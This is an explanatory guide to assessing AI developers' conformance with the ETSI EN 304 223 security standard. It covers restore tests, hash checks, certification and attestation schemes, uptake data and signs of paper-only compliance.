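Reading documents takes the least effort, but a document mostly shows what the company intended. Interviews show whether the people who do the work know about the rule, so the assessor should talk to the engineer who runs the backups as well as the manager who signed the policy. Testing the measure takes longest but gives the best evidence that it works.

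The assessor should report the verdict on each requirement. A company that meets 48 of the 49 requirements scores 98%, even if the one it fails is protecting customers' data.

ETSI plans to publish its own method for assessing conformance with EN 304 223, as TS 104 216. In January 2026 techUK described it as still in development. In May, iTeh's *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC*, a reseller's catalogue page, listed 17 published standards from the responsible committee, none recognisable as TS 104 216. The catalogue identifies documents by internal codes, so this is only weak evidence that the method remains unpublished, but assessors should not assume that an official method is available.

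The closest precedent is TS 103 701, which ETSI published in 2021 for testing connected devices against EN 303 645. The manufacturer fills in two forms, one listing the provisions it claims to meet and one explaining how. A laboratory then checks whether the design described on the forms would meet each provision, and whether the device matches the description. Each test ends in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. ETSI could reuse most of this for AI, but many of the AI provisions concern how an organisation works, so the assessor would need access to its staff and computers as well as the product.

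### Published hashes: an easy check

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release hashes for the model components they make available to others. As long as the 40-person company uses its drafting tool only in-house, the assessor should record "not applicable" and the reason, because "pass" would suggest that someone had done a check.

Suppose the company starts selling the tool to other shops as a download. The assessor downloads it as a customer would, lists the model files, computes a hash for each and compares them with the hashes the company has published. This takes a few minutes. If the company has published a hash for the weights but not for the configuration file, the company fails the check, because altering that file can change how the model behaves.

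A pass can mean very little, though, because Hugging Face automatically displays a hash for each large file. A developer that uploads its weights there may therefore meet much of the provision without doing anything else. The assessor should also ask how customers could get the correct hash if an attacker took over the developer's account.

### Restoring a known good state: a live test

A company that has never tried a restore breaks ETSI's requirement to test its recovery plan, even if its backups are perfect. At the 40-person company, the test might run like this:

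1. The assessor picks one of the ten saved releases at random, so that staff cannot prepare the easiest one.
2. An engineer who did not build that release restores it to an empty machine from the offline backup, using only the written plan.
3. The assessor compares the hashes of the weights, system prompt, settings and libraries with those recorded at release.
4. The restored tool drafts replies to 50 stored test messages, and the assessor compares them with the drafts saved at the time.
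5. The engineer shows that the restored dataset leaves out messages that customers have since asked the company to delete.

The drafts may not match word for word, even with random variation turned off, because different chips round numbers differently. The assessor should look for changes in meaning, such as a refund offer that was not in the original draft.

Timing the test can reveal gaps in the plan. Copying 16 gigabytes from an external drive at 100 MB per second takes less than three minutes. If the restore takes six hours, most of that time probably went on something the plan left out, such as a password that only one person knew.

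One successful restore is limited evidence. If two of the ten releases are unusable, testing one at random has an 80% chance of missing both, and testing five different releases still has a 22% chance. A successful restore also can't show that the release predates a break-in. To check that, the assessor has to ask how staff would work out when a break-in began, and judge whether the company's logs go back far enough for them to do so.

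### "Proportionate protections": a judgement

Provision 5.2.1-4.2 requires a company's protections for its weights and training data to be proportionate, but two competent assessors can disagree about whether they are. They will disagree less if they settle the facts first.

The company might say that it protects its adapted model and archive with encryption, access for two named people and an alert on bulk export. The assessor can ask a third employee to try to open the files, and export 1,000 messages to see whether an alert arrives. If no alert arrives, the company fails, and nobody needs to debate what is proportionate.

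If the controls work, the assessor turns to the company's reasoning. The company should have written down who might want the files, what harm they could do to the company and its customers, and which further protections it rejected and why.

The assessor also needs an external benchmark, such as RAND's SL2 or ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), whose examples include a company's chatbot for customers. A useful verdict specifies which attackers the assessor considered, for instance "adequate against criminals and curious employees, not assessed against states". For important systems, two assessors should write their verdicts separately before comparing them. If they still disagree after discussion, recording "inconclusive" with both sets of reasons is more honest than recording a pass.

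### Who does the checking

| | Cost to the developer | Independence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Staff time | None | Faults the developer doesn't know about or would rather not mention |
| Customer audit | Staff time for every customer that asks | High, unless the customer cannot afford to lose the supplier | Anything that customer doesn't use |
| Independent certification | Fees, preparation and renewals | Moderate, because the developer chooses and pays the certifier | Systems outside the certificate's scope, changes after the visit |
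| Attestation to a government | Staff and legal time | None, although lying can be a crime | The same faults as self-declaration, unless officials check |

Self-declaration is a reasonable start for a small company, because filling in the form honestly will reveal gaps, but it gives anyone else poor evidence that the work has been done. In 2019 the US Defense Department's inspector general audited contractors whose contracts required them to follow NIST's security controls, and found that they were not consistently using basic measures such as multifactor authentication and strong passwords. The department has since begun to phase in outside certification.

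The US government tried attestation on a large scale for ordinary software. CISA released the Secure Software Development Attestation Form in March 2024. A chief executive, or an employee authorized to bind the company, signed it to confirm that the company used practices such as separate build environments, multifactor authentication and checks for vulnerabilities. Companies could submit an approved outside assessment instead. The form drew on NIST's general software framework and did not cover training data or model weights.

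Agencies had little means of checking whether the signed attestations were accurate. In January 2025 President Biden ordered CISA to check a sample of them against supporting evidence, with the government able to refer failures to the attorney general. President Trump cancelled those provisions in June 2025. When the White House budget office withdrew its instruction to agencies in January 2026, it argued that collecting attestations had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. That complaint may be fair, but the government dropped the checks before anyone could learn how many attestations were accurate.

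The EU is preparing a voluntary attestation framework for open-source software under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission was still waiting for a consultant's final report, according to minutes it published in July (European Commission, 2026). The framework could help the 40-person company, because the volunteers who maintain a free library have no sales department to answer the company's questions.

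Independent certification for AI is growing, but it matters what each certificate covers. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports that BSI, the UK's national standards body, launched schemes in October for high-risk biometrics, language-model performance and product risk management. A buyer would not learn from a certificate for a model's performance who can copy its weights.

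Buyers also need a way to judge the certifiers. iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists accreditation alongside testing, inspection and certification. Accreditation means that a separate body examines whether a laboratory or certifier is competent. The UK government has recognised that the quality of third-party assurance is a problem, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explores ways to support a high-quality market. Until a scheme for EN 304 223 is established, a buyer who sees a certificate should ask exactly which standard it refers to, what its scope is and which body accredited the certifier.

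A certificate can also go out of date quickly. If an auditor visits in January and the company fine-tunes its model again in March, the auditor has never seen the version in use. In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), ETSI argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing, and proposes automated, ongoing assessment instead. In the 40-person company, a program could compare the stored hashes every night and repeat the tests with hidden instructions before each release. These checks would cover the model well, but a program cannot decide whether a supplier's excuse is convincing or a protection is proportionate, so people would still have to review those provisions.

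### How many developers follow the guidance

The 80% support in the UK's 2024 consultation does not measure how many developers follow the guidance, because someone can sincerely support a code without following it.

A survey from the same year gives a better idea of practice. IFF Research, working for the government, interviewed 350 UK businesses that used AI or planned to. Of these, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI, and another 13% did not know whether they had any. The interviews took place before the UK Code existed, so they provide a baseline, not a measure of its effect. They also relied on businesses' own accounts, so the other 40% could include businesses that had only once told staff not to paste secrets into a chatbot.

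Publicity for the European Standard does not yet include figures on its use. The AI Standards Hub expected the UK government and its partners to promote training, workshops and mappings to help organisations apply it. ETSI's May article, *A world first* (2026), promotes the standard and describes the organisations that helped develop it, but does not give the number of organisations that follow it.

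An older British scheme suggests that uptake could be slow. Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, certifies that an organisation has five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access control and defences against malware. The simplest certificate costs a small company a few hundred pounds. In the government's 2024 survey of 2,000 businesses, 12% had heard of the scheme and 3% said they followed it. Some large customers insist on the certificate, and without that pressure even fewer businesses would probably follow the scheme. AI developers are more technical than the average business, so more of them may follow the AI guidance. However, it is a free standard with no certificate, so they would have less proof that they had followed it.

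Outsiders judging the leading developers rely mostly on published policies. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index rated seven companies on 33 indicators, and the best overall grade was a C+. That grade covers safety and governance as a whole, so a company could raise it without changing its security. Neither the index nor the estimate that leading companies are at roughly SL3 involved an assessor trying to copy the model weights.

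### Whether the guidance prevents incidents

EN 304 223 cites no study of whether following its provisions reduces incidents. In a May article, ETSI promises that the standard will "uplift and strengthen essential security controls" and lower compliance costs, but gives no figures for either. The standard was only five months old at the time, so the lack of results should not count against it.

A good study would also need many companies. If 5% of AI developers have a serious incident each year and the guidance halves that rate, researchers would need about 900 developers that follow the guidance and 900 that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. They would also need to count incidents the same way in both groups. A developer that follows the guidance keeps better logs, so it may report more incidents because it notices more. Poisoned training data may go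 unnoticed for years in either group.

Evidence for individual measures, such as PyTorch's restricted loader, is stronger. Tests show that such measures can work when applied correctly, but not that a company claiming to follow the guidance will apply them correctly, or that attackers won't find another way in.

Cyber Essentials provides some indirect evidence about whole schemes. Researchers at Lancaster University examined whether the scheme's five protections would stop attackers from exploiting 200 known vulnerabilities over the internet on small companies' networks. The protections fully or partly countered all but a handful. This method avoids comparing different kinds of company, but it assumes that every protection is in place.

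The UK government also reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. But careful companies are more likely to get certified, which could explain a large part of the difference, though this selection would have to be extreme to explain all of it. Suppose the certificate had no effect, and careful companies made claims in 1% of years and careless ones in 5%. If 90% of certified companies were careful, compared with 30% of the rest, certified companies would still make 63% fewer claims.

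St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, provides more persuasive evidence on this point. It required more than 2,000 partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, the version in which an assessor tests the protections, and reported that security incidents fell by about 80%. Careless businesses could not opt out, so selection is a much weaker explanation for the fall. But other things may have changed over the same period, and the company counted its own incidents.

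Together, these results make it likely that basic security measures prevent many ordinary attacks, and the AI guidance includes several of the same measures. The results provide almost no evidence about the AI-specific parts of the guidance, such as keeping records of training data, or about defending against theft by a state. A developer with limited time should therefore start with access control, updates and tested backups, then add the AI-specific measures that address a threat it can describe.

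Governments could cheaply get better evidence of whether the guidance helps. If a government offered free help with EN 304 223 to more small developers than it could serve at once, it could choose the first group by lottery and, a year later, compare that group's incidents with those of the developers still waiting. It could get results sooner than by waiting for real attacks if it planted harmless test files in both groups' downloads and datasets, with their consent, and counted how many each group caught.

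### Signs of compliance on paper only

A company under pressure from a customer can write all the documents in two weeks. The following signs may mean that it hasn't done the work they describe, but each can have an innocent explanation, so the assessor should treat it as a reason to run a test and not as proof of failure.

| What the assessor sees | Possible innocent explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
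| An inventory with no dates, or the same date on every line | The company has just moved to a new system | Pick a machine from the latest cloud bill and look for it in the inventory |
| A recovery plan with no record of a test | Someone tested it and kept no notes | Ask for a restore that afternoon |
| Identical answers from several suppliers | They use the same compliance software | Ask each for a dated document about its own systems |
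| Access reviews that never remove anyone | The team is small and nobody has left | Compare the list of users with the payroll |
| A risk assessment that recommends nothing new | The company did the work earlier | Ask what changed after the previous assessment |

Identical supplier answers are easy to miss because different employees often read them. The 40-person company can spot them by putting all the answers to one question side by side. If three vendors say in the same words that they "take security extremely seriously", the company can conclude that they bought the same template, but it has learned nothing about their security.

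The assessor should also look for records of failures. A record that a restore failed in March because a library was missing, then succeeded in April, is better evidence than a flawless plan. Suppliers will hide such records if customers punish them for every failure, so a customer should ask what the supplier did about a fault before deciding whether to hold it against them.
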